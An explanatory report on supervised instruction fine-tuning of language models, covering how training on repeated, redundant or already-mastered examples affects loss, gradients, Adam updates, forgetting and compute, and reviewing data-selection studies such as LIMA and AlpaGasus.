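# Overfitting and wasted compute when language models are fine-tuned on repeated or already-mastered instructions

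## What is instruction fine-tuning, and what counts as repeated, redundant or mastered data?

Instruction fine-tuning trains a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the textbook RLHF Book, a pretrained model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model replies "The capital of France is Paris." Developers fine-tune the model on pairs of instructions and responses, a method usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

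The datasets vary enormously in size. Soon after ChatGPT came out, sets of ten thousand human-written examples were among the best available. RLHF Book now estimates that around a million prompts are enough for an excellent general model, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. It is much less settled whether a particular model needs every pair in its dataset, and how many times it should train on them.

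### The loss

Before training, software wraps each instruction-response pair in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, then splits the text into tokens. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of data selection, divides the token sequence into the instruction, which serves only as input, and the reference response, which the model learns to reproduce. According to *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a popular training library, the library does the same by default for such pairs, leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss.

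The loss is the summed negative log-probability of the response tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here x is the instruction, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the reference response, and p is the probability the model gives a token, given everything to the right of the bar. Tokens with a low probability add a lot to the sum, and tokens with a probability near 1 add almost nothing. The model predicts each token from the instruction and the earlier reference tokens, even where it would have generated different ones.

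The reference response in the France pair consists of six words, a full stop and an end marker, which makes eight tokens if each word counts as one. Suppose the untrained model's most likely reply is just "Paris", so it gives the opening "The" a probability of 0.1. After "The", it gives each remaining token a probability of 0.95. Training then raises the probability of "The" to 0.9.

| | Before training | After training |
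|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of each other token | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Loss, summed over the response | 2.66 | 0.46 |
| Loss per token | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 1.39 | 1.06 |
| Token accuracy | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every reference token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to giving each one a probability of 1/2. Token accuracy is the share of reference tokens that are the model's top prediction. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tracked token accuracy on training data containing long written-out reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B predicted about 76% of the tokens correctly after one pass over a large dataset, and all of them after 32 passes over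 a small one.

In the France example, the word "The" accounts for 2.30 of the 2.66 units of loss. The model had the right answer before training, so this pair teaches it almost only how to phrase that answer. A high loss on a reference response is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

### Epochs, learning rates and LoRA

A training run goes through the dataset in batches. For each batch, the software computes the loss, finds the direction to move each weight to lower it, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. This adjustment is called an update, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one full pass over the training set.

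The number of updates in an epoch depends on the batch size. With 5,000 examples, an epoch has 625 updates at a batch size of 8 and about 78 at a batch size of 64. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared batch sizes at the company Baseten on four customer datasets. After one epoch, the smaller batches, which made more updates, had reached a lower loss. A study that compares more repetition with more data therefore has to keep the total number of updates, the update budget, the same. Kopiczko and colleagues used one example per batch, so 51,200 updates could cover either one epoch of 51,200 examples or 128 epochs of 400.

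The learning rate matters as much as the number of epochs. Fine-tuning normally uses a much lower learning rate than pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, RLHF Book gives a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Ten passes in tiny steps may change a model less than two passes in large ones, so a recommended number of epochs is of little use without the learning rate used with it.

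Full fine-tuning lets every weight in the model move. The main alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheaper method. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction to a weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α is a constant. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-64 correction to it holds about 524,000, or 3% as many. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by a factor of up to 10,000.

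On datasets of ordinary size, LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. In all 72 matched comparisons by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning did at least as well on held-out loss, but LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found no difference on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, though LoRA fell behind once a dataset exceeded what its few weights could store. The two methods need different learning rates. Thinking Machines put LoRA's best rate at about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, while O'Neill and colleagues put it at about 33 times (10⁻³ against roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵). So a result on repetition from one method may not carry over to the other at the same settings.

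### Validation loss, overfitting and pass@k

Training loss is the loss on the examples the model trains on. Validation loss is the average loss on reference responses that developers hold out of training. Overfitting, in the general sense, means that a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on unseen ones. If training loss per token goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.1 over three epochs while validation loss goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 1.1, the model has overfitted in the third epoch, at least as measured by loss.

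"Performance" can mean the loss or the quality of the answers, and the two often improve together. When O'Neill and colleagues held the model, dataset and training method fixed and varied only the learning rate and batch size, runs with lower validation loss tended to produce better answers. The rank correlations were between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking the runs from lowest to highest loss also ranked them from best to worst answers. This relationship did not hold across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but still scored worse on them.

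Within a single run, more training can also raise validation loss without making a model's answers worse. Suppose a model has become very sure that answers begin "The capital of". It will assign a low probability to a held-out reference response that is just "Madrid", so validation loss goes up even though the model still names the right city. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses the term over-memorization for a state in which test perplexity has risen sharply but test accuracy has held steady. Kopiczko and colleagues found that accuracy on hard reasoning problems even improved while validation loss was rising. Whether their models overfitted depends on whether one judges by loss or by accuracy, so the word is best avoided here unless the measure is stated.

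Accuracy itself has more than one version. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 problems and solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They estimate the figure by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this quantity over the problems:

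$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that none of the k samples picked from the n is correct. If two of ten samples are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

At large k, pass@k measures coverage, which is how far the model still gives useful probability to good responses, including ones it seldom produces. Training that concentrates most of the probability on one way of answering can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100, and a test that samples one answer per question would not show the drop.

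### Repeated, redundant and mastered examples

People who say that a dataset has too much in it may have any of three situations in mind.

A repeated example is one the model trains on more than once, such as the France pair in a three-epoch run or a pair that appears twice in the dataset. Accidental duplicates are easy to introduce because public datasets share examples. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) merged several collections of problems and removed a question only if its full text appeared inside another one. Even this cautious rule removed 27.2% of the mathematics problems and 7.5% of the programming ones. The data was for reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for correct answers, but SFT datasets draw on many of the same sources. A single epoch over a merged dataset can therefore train the model on some examples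 several times.

Whether two examples count as the same is partly a choice. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for preparing training data. Its exact filter compares instruction and response together, so it keeps one question with two differently worded answers as two examples. A looser filter compares overlapping runs of characters, and another compares meaning.

A redundant example teaches little beyond what other examples in the dataset already teach. "Which city is France's capital?" adds next to nothing to a dataset that already has a question about France's capital. A question about Spain's capital is also redundant if the dataset is meant to teach the form of a short factual answer, but not if it is meant to teach geography.

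*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, reports that many responses in the models' machine-written instruction data, especially for programming, followed the same pattern. The developers converted prompts and responses into vectors, removed the 10% to 20% of the data that was most similar, and saw no harm to the model's core abilities. This is decent evidence that the removed data was redundant, but it is no evidence that the model could already do the tasks, because the procedure measures only how similar the examples are to one another.

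A mastered example is one the current model already handles. The France pair is mastered for almost any recent model, whether or not the dataset contains anything like it, but it may not be mastered for a very small model. Mastery also changes during training, since an example that is new in the first epoch can be fully memorized by the tenth.

The quality of a model's own answer and the probability it gives the reference response are two ways to judge mastery, and they can disagree. In the worked example, the untrained model correctly answers "Paris" but gives the reference response a low probability because of its first word. Conversely, a model may predict each line of a long derivation well from the correct lines before it, and so have a low loss, but make a mistake in the third line when it writes the derivation alone.

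Papers use these terms differently. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, call a training point redundant when the model has already learnt it and its loss can fall no further. This report calls such a point mastered. Qin and colleagues sort selection methods by the quality, diversity and importance of the data. Diversity methods target redundant examples, while importance methods account for the particular model's ability, so mastery falls under importance.

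### Two claims about wasted data

*IterSelectTune* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons against fine-tuning on a full dataset. The first is waste, since training on all the data is "often unnecessary" when the model may have already mastered certain instructions. The second is harm, since further fine-tuning on repeated data "may cause model overfitting". Here, "repeated" could mean extra epochs on the same data or material the model knew beforehand.

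Testing the claim about mastery requires finding the examples a given model already handles, training with and without them, and comparing the results on unseen tasks. The comparison also needs a random subset of the same size as the reduced dataset, to show whether the model did well because the mastered examples were removed or because a smaller dataset was enough. Song and colleagues compare training on selected fractions of a dataset with training on all of it, which is relevant only to the claim about mastery.

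Testing the claim about repetition requires a different experiment, one that keeps the examples the same and varies the number of passes. To test whether fresh data would have been a better use of the compute, the experiment must also keep the number of updates fixed. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might gain nothing from the instructions it has mastered and still benefit from sixteen passes over the rest.

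## What does a training step on a mastered example do, and what does it cost?

As a model gets better at predicting a reference response, each training step on that response changes the model less but takes as many operations as before. This is why mastered examples are said to waste compute. The claim that they also do harm needs more explanation, because it is not obvious how such small changes could do much damage.

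### The gradient of the loss

At each position in the response, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If y is the reference token, the loss at that position is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of some token v. The first term gives −1 if v is the reference token and 0 otherwise. The second gives the softmax probability of v. So

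$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

The gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the reference token and 0 everywhere else. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, raising the reference token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and lowering every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. Backpropagation passes this gradient back through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight.

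| Probability of the reference token | Loss | Size of the gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A token to which the model assigns probability 0.20 has 160 times the loss and 80 times the gradient of a token at 0.99. Neither the loss nor the gradient reaches zero, because a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinitely large gap between the logits.

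All this assumes that mastery means assigning a high probability to the reference response. The gradient can still be large when a model already answers correctly. In the France example, the gradient on the opening word "The" is 0.9 before training.

### The cost in operations

The usual estimate for training a model with N parameters is 6N floating-point operations per token. This doesn't depend on the loss, so a mastered example takes as much compute as an unfamiliar one of the same length. The forward pass takes 2N operations, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4N, because it does two calculations of that size, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the gradients that earlier layers need. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which matter more in long texts. With LoRA, the total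 drops to roughly 4N because the frozen weights need no gradients.

One epoch of fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, each with 500 tokens of instruction and response, processes 50 million tokens. At 4.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, that takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 100 minutes on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Ten epochs would take almost 17 hours, and the last epoch would use as much compute as the first even if the model had memorized nearly everything by then.

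The share of this compute that goes to low-loss tokens depends on the data. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measured the proportion of such tokens for Qwen3-8B on long mathematical solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. About 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before fine-tuning, meaning that the model gave them a probability above about 0.90, and about 75% did afterwards. If the same shares held in the example above, between 1.3 × 10¹⁸ and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per epoch would go to such tokens. Long solutions contain a lot of routine calculation, though, so the shares may be quite different for short instructions. Even for the same problems, solutions written by another model, gpt-oss-120b, had a larger proportion of high-loss tokens.

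Some of the compute spent on low-loss tokens is useful, because the model must process the beginning of a response to predict the end. Leaving a low-loss token out of the loss saves very little compute, since later tokens still depend on its forward pass and most of its backward pass. Skipping whole examples saves more, but finding the ones to skip also takes compute.

Some evidence also suggests that low-loss tokens are useful to train on. *ProFit* (2026) compared two ways of training on only some of the tokens. Training only on tokens below a probability threshold did very badly, and was worse than training on all tokens at every threshold. Training only on tokens above the threshold did better than training on all of them. *ProFit*'s explanation is that high-probability tokens carry the logical structure of a response, while low-probability ones are often just one choice of wording among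 several. Another possible reason is that training on well-predicted tokens keeps them well predicted. If updates for other tokens make those predictions worse, their loss rises, and so does the gradient that corrects them.

So the size of a gradient is a poor guide to how useful it is. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern across whole datasets. Models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions reached a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for models trained on the gpt-oss-120b solutions. But the models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions scored worse on mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% with the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and 62.7% with the gpt-oss-120b solutions.

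### Mastered tokens and mastered responses

Suppose a model gives each of 500 reference tokens a probability of 0.99. The loss per token is 0.010 and the perplexity is 1.01, which looks like near-perfect mastery. But the probability of the exact sequence is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

The model will write this response about once in 150 attempts if it samples its answers, and every time if it always picks the most likely token. For the response to come up in half of the samples, the average token would need a probability of about 0.9986.

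Average loss can also hide a poorly learned token that decides the answer. If a response has 499 tokens with probability 0.999 and one with probability 0.20, its loss per token is 0.004, less than half that of the first response. A filter based on average loss would therefore rank it as better mastered. But if the 0.20 token is the digit that decides the answer, the model gets the problem wrong four times out of five.

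Small gradients also add up, so a long mastered response can affect a model more than the figure for a single token would suggest. In the first response, the 500 components of 0.01 sum to 5, while the weak token in the second contributes 0.80. This comparison is rough because gradients from different positions point in different directions and partly cancel once they reach the weights.

### Where the extra probability comes from

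The loss falls whenever the probability of the reference token rises, however high it already is. Probabilities sum to 1, so the increase has to come from other tokens. Suppose the reference opens with "The", which has probability 0.60, while "Paris" has 0.35 and all other tokens together have 0.05. The gradient components are −0.40 for "The", +0.35 for "Paris" and +0.05 for the rest. The step therefore pushes "Paris" down seven times as hard as all the other alternatives combined, even though "Paris" is also a good opening. The gradient doesn't depend on which alternatives are valid, and it pushes down hardest on those to which the model assigns the most probability.

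*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) describes a floor below which a drop in training loss reflects only memorized randomness, such as different phrasings of one fact. If half of all good answers open with "The" and half with "Paris", the lowest average loss a model can reach on that token is 0.69, by giving each word a probability of 0.5. A model that gives 0.99 to the opening it trained on has a loss of 0.01 on that opening but 4.61 when a held-out reference uses the other, so its average on new data is 2.31. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi et al., 2026) tested standard SFT on a toy task of finding routes through graphs with eight valid paths each. Standard SFT gave the best pass@1 but a worse pass@8 than methods that stop training on responses the model already fits.

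For language models on realistic tasks, the evidence is less direct. In *SoFT*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced the one-hot target with a softer one that raises the reference token's probability only to a set floor and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model's predictions. A token already above the floor keeps the original prediction as its target, so its gradient is zero at the start of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 36,000 responses in mathematics, code, science and general reasoning. The geometric mean of its scores on eight benchmarks, with four attempts per problem, was 62.9 before training, 59.5 after standard SFT and 65.9 after training with the softer targets. The softer targets also moved the model's predictions only about a tenth as far from the original as SFT did.

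This fits the idea that pushing well-predicted tokens towards certainty does damage, but it does not isolate that effect, because the softer targets also weaken the training on tokens the model predicts badly. That may account for some or all of the gain. Standard SFT also did not harm every model. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it raised the mean from 50.8 to 53.5, and the softer targets reached 54.2.

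### How training on one response changes the others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the most detailed account of how probability moves between responses. They ask how one gradient step on a training example u changes the model's log-probabilities on some other input o. To a first approximation, the answer is a product of three terms and the learning rate η:

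$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta \, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

G is the gradient derived above, predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, and gives the size and direction of the update. K measures how similar the two inputs are to the model, meaning how much changing the weights to fit one also changes the logits of the other. A depends only on the current probabilities for o and keeps their sum at 1. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the effect of K with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" when the input is a 9, because the two digits look alike.

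Training a language model on a reference response should also raise the probability of similar responses, but the increase in the reference's probability lowers the probability of all other responses. To see which effect is stronger, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two dialogue datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of various responses to 500 of the training prompts.

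The reference responses became more likely throughout the run. ChatGPT's rephrasings of them became slightly more likely at first and then less likely for the rest of the run, as did a less preferred answer to the same question. Random strings of words, which have little in common with the reference, became less likely from the start. Responses to other questions in the training set kept becoming more likely, even when paired with the wrong question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

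The most relevant result for mastered examples is the turning point in the rephrasings. Ren and Sutherland attribute it to the shrinking gradient, which leaves less upward pull on similar responses until the downward push dominates. The term A suggests another reason. For a single token, the log-probability changes by the gain in that token's own logit minus the average gain over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose a step raises the reference token's logit by 0.10 and a similar token's by 0.03, and leaves the other logits unchanged. Early in training, if each of the two tokens has a probability of 0.1, the average gain is 0.013, so the similar token gains 0.017 in log-probability. Once the model has mastered the reference, with the reference token at 0.90 and the similar token at 0.05, the average gain is 0.0915, so the same logit changes lower the similar token's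 log-probability by 0.0615.

These are good measurements of likelihood, repeated on two model families, and the pattern matches the theory. They don't show that the models' answers became worse or less varied. Testing that would require sampling answers from the models, because a rephrasing can lose a lot of log-probability and still be one of many acceptable answers the model might produce.

### What Adam does with small gradients

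So far a small gradient has meant a small step. This is true of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. But developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the gradient for each weight:

$$\text{update} = -\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. If a weight receives the same gradient g at every step, m is close to g and √v is close to the absolute value of g, so the update is about η in size whatever g is. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states more generally that when ε is zero, multiplying all gradients by a positive constant leaves Adam's updates unchanged. With the default ε, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ still produces an update that is 99% of η.

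Not every mastered example gets a full-sized step. When one appears in a batch with unmastered examples, their larger gradients determine the squared-gradient average v, and the mastered example's contribution stays small. Small gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in the gradient average m. Because v often averages over hundreds of steps, it stays high for some time after the loss has dropped, which keeps steps small. The risk of full-sized steps is greatest in a long run where the model has mastered nearly everything and the remaining gradients keep pointing the same way.

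The closest test concerns tokens that are absent from the new data, which also produce tiny, persistent gradients. Because these tokens are never the reference, the softmax pushes their probability down a little at every training position. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters on new material, mainly Korean text, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the kinds of text the models had learned before. They then raised ε for the output layer alone, which shrinks the updates to weights with tiny gradients. In the seven settings where training was stable, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reducing learning on the new material.

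The damage shrank when Han and colleagues changed the suspected cause, which is strong evidence that Adam can turn negligible gradients into real damage. The evidence about mastered instructions is much weaker. On Alpaca, a standard set of English instructions, the same change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Most of the tokens the models needed to retain also appear in that data, so few of them get the steady downward push. None of these experiments isolates Adam's effect on examples a language model has already mastered.

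In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for 30 epochs on 1 to 16 images per class. Average accuracy was 14.5% with Adam and 74.9% with SGD. When they scaled down Adam's learning rate so that its first step matched SGD's, Adam reached 76.0%. The running average v was too small for such a tiny dataset even before the first update, and it shrank further as the model fitted the images. Because correcting the initial scale fixed most of the problem, the result is a warning about using Adam on very small datasets more than about mastery.

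Adam's updates include gradients from earlier batches, so a step on a mastered example also depends on the examples that came before it. *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, shows that AdamW keeps moving the weights even when the current gradient is exactly zero, through the stored average of past gradients, m, and through weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, studied this effect in three families of language models that gave less and less probability to previously learned answers as they learned a new task. The decline came mainly from older gradients of the new task, while recent ones tended to protect the old answers.

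*The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) reported that adaptive optimizers such as Adam can become unstable in cycles very late in training. In each cycle, the weights of the last layer grow quickly, the training loss spikes, and the weights settle again. Without explicit regularization, sudden late improvements on unseen data happened almost only when one of these cycles began.

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence against blaming low-loss steps for forgetting. They prove that, for SGD, the forgetting in one step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss, so high-loss batches could cause the most forgetting. Their method therefore lowers the learning rate when the recent loss is high and raises it, up to a cap, when the recent loss is low. In practice they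 used AdamW, with which a higher learning rate does mean larger steps on the low-loss batches.

On average, the adaptive schedule removed 93% of the forgetting and matched standard SFT's performance on the new tasks. When Qwen3-4B learned facts about 200 fictional authors, both methods reached about 83% accuracy on questions about them. Standard SFT lowered the model's scores on four general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, while the adaptive schedule did not lower the average. If low-loss steps were a main cause of forgetting, making them larger should have increased it. However, the models were bad at these tasks to begin with, so the low-loss batches contained material they had only just learned. Prashant and colleagues also measured forgetting by benchmark accuracy, which can hold steady while a model loses some of its alternative ways of answering.

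## Is the whole dataset needed, or does a part of it do as well?

If a training step on a mastered example changes a model so little, a developer should be able to leave out many examples and still get an equally good model. Since 2023, a series of studies has reported this, and often that a small part of a dataset gives a better model than the whole. *IterSelectTune* reports a better model from about 20% of the data. But a smaller dataset can give a better model for reasons unrelated to mastery, and most of these studies cannot distinguish between the possible reasons.

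### LIMA and AlpaGasus

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter model LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" was that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to teach it what format to answer in.

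For comparison, the LIMA researchers fine-tuned LIMA's base model on Alpaca, whose 52,000 responses came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Crowd workers compared the two fine-tuned models' answers to 300 new prompts and preferred LIMA's more often. They also rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the results were similar.

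LIMA is good evidence that a little careful data can beat a lot of mediocre data. It is often cited as proof that most instruction data is unnecessary, but it doesn't show which of Alpaca's examples were superfluous. Its 1,000 examples were never part of Alpaca, and the two datasets differ in who wrote the responses, how long they are and what they cover. A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to testing whether part of a dataset is enough. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers from the forum network Stack Exchange and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples, filtering for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold did not raise it.

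Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *AlpaGasus*, where the small dataset was part of the large one. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 4.5, which left 9,229 of 52,002. They then used the same settings to train LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset, on all of Alpaca, and on a random 9,000 examples. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes on the subset and 80 minutes on all of Alpaca.

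GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 730 prompts and rated the filtered model's above those of both alternatives. In a small human study of the 13B models, the filtered model won 63 comparisons against the one trained on all of Alpaca, lost 33 and tied 64. It had little or no advantage on tests with fixed answers. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, the filtered 7B model scored 33.8% and the full-data model 33.0%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the filtered model scored 38.8% and the full-data model 40.9%.

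Later work has challenged both results. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. Models trained on these examples beat models trained on the LIMA and AlpaGasus selections, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as judges. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's data with one trained on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. On maths questions, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers, even though many of them were wrong.

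### Four reasons a part can beat the whole

A subset may leave out wrong or poor responses, which would have taught the model mistakes. It may leave out duplicates, which use up updates and give a few items too much weight. It may leave out examples the model has already mastered, so a larger share of training goes to the rest. Or it may happen to keep responses of a style or length that the judge scores higher, in which case the model gets better grades without being more capable.

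Only one of these, the removal of mastered examples, would support the claim that training a model on what it can already do wastes compute. LIMA cannot isolate any of the four, because its data differs from Alpaca's in all these respects at once. AlpaGasus separates them better. Its random subset rules out that any 9,000 examples would have done as well, and two further results suggest that poor responses were the main problem. When Chen and colleagues trained on random thirds and two-thirds of the 9,229 accepted examples, the models got worse, so the accepted examples were not redundant. When they lowered the threshold to 4.0, which let in another 30,000 examples, the model was worse than with the 9,229 alone.

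AlpaGasus is not evidence about mastery, however. ChatGPT rated each instruction and response without information about the model to be trained, so the 7B and 13B models got the same examples. If anything, the filter may have favoured easy instructions, because text-davinci-003 was most likely to answer those correctly.

Other studies find that selection helps most where the data is bad. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) selected 10,000 examples from each of three datasets and reported the largest gains on noisier ones. On one such dataset, training on the selected examples beat training on the full data by 4.9 points with a Llama 3 model and 3.3 points with a Qwen2.5 model. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on selected tenths of a dataset beat the model trained on all of it on nearly every test. The paper attributes this to both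 redundancy and noise, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Different selection methods did best on different tests, so they probably weren't all finding the same good examples.

Many of the early results depended on model judges, which may favor long responses, so bias in the judges is a serious problem. But selecting by length can also help on tests with fixed answers. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) grouped examples by topic and selected by length within each group. With Llama3-8B, this gave a higher average score than any of five random subsets, on both of the datasets they tried. With Qwen2-7B, it did no better than random selection. These results suggest that long responses sometimes contain more to learn from, so judge bias cannot fully explain the benefit of selecting them.

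### Duplicates and near-duplicates

If an item appears k times in a dataset and the run lasts E epochs, the model trains on it kE times. In a three-epoch run, an item with five copies gets 15 passes, while an item without duplicates gets three. A developer who looks only at the number of epochs may therefore underestimate how often the model trains on duplicated items.

Duplicates also give the repeated questions more weight in training. If 100 questions appear 20 times each in a dataset of 10,000 rows and 8,000 others appear once, those 100 are 1.2% of the distinct questions but receive 20% of the training. In most of the later passes over them, the model will be training on responses it has already mastered.

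Near-duplicates, such as two wordings of one question, have a similar effect, but counting them requires a measure of similarity. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each conversation by a few active features out of many thousands. Their method builds a subset step by step, each time adding the example that most increases a total score. Each feature contributes to this score roughly in proportion to

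$$t^{\gamma}, \quad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

where t is how strongly the examples chosen so far express the feature. With γ = ½, the first example of a feature adds 1 to the score, the second adds 0.41 and the tenth adds 0.16. A near-duplicate of something already in the subset therefore has little chance of selection.

Cui and colleagues selected 50,000 of the 939,000 conversations in Tülu 3, an open instruction dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. Their full method also weights examples by quality, but they ran a version without the weighting, which comes closest to testing redundancy alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 60.5 with this version, 57.3 with a random 50,000 conversations and 56.5 with the full dataset.

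The three-point gain over random selection is less impressive because the random run looks unlucky. It scored 66.7 on MMLU, while the full dataset and all eight other selection methods scored between 77.5 and 78.3. A random subset of Tülu 3 is also quite varied already. Cui and colleagues measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the conversations' vectors spread out, and got 156 for the random subset and 158 for their own.

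There is little evidence that near-duplicates do much harm in ordinary instruction data. The Ling developers removed similar examples without harm, which is consistent with this. Removing near-duplicates seems to be a safe way to save compute, but it is less certain to improve the model.

### How much can one task lose?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, looked for redundancy in the mix of instruction data used to train LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, by cutting one kind of data at a time. They picked a dataset for each of six tasks, including image captioning, conversation about images, text-only conversation and two kinds of question answering. They halved one dataset repeatedly, until 12.5% of it was left, and retrained the model on the new mixture each time.

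In most cases, removing 87.5% of a task's data changed the scores on three benchmarks only slightly. Removing half of the conversations about images even improved the model's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The exceptions were the question-answering tasks. Cutting the open-ended questions lowered scores by 8% on one benchmark, and cutting the multiple-choice questions lowered them by 7% on another. This is not surprising, since the benchmarks themselves consist of questions. Removing conversation data might have affected scores on a benchmark of long conversations quite differently.

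Each cut left the other tasks' data intact, and some of that data probably trains the same skills, so these results don't show that 87.5% of the whole dataset is dispensable. When Liu and colleagues reduced the whole dataset at once, to a random 100,000 of its 665,000 examples, the 7B model kept 95.2% of its average score. Three other image models kept between 95.7% and 97.4% with a random 15%. These losses are modest for an 85% cut.

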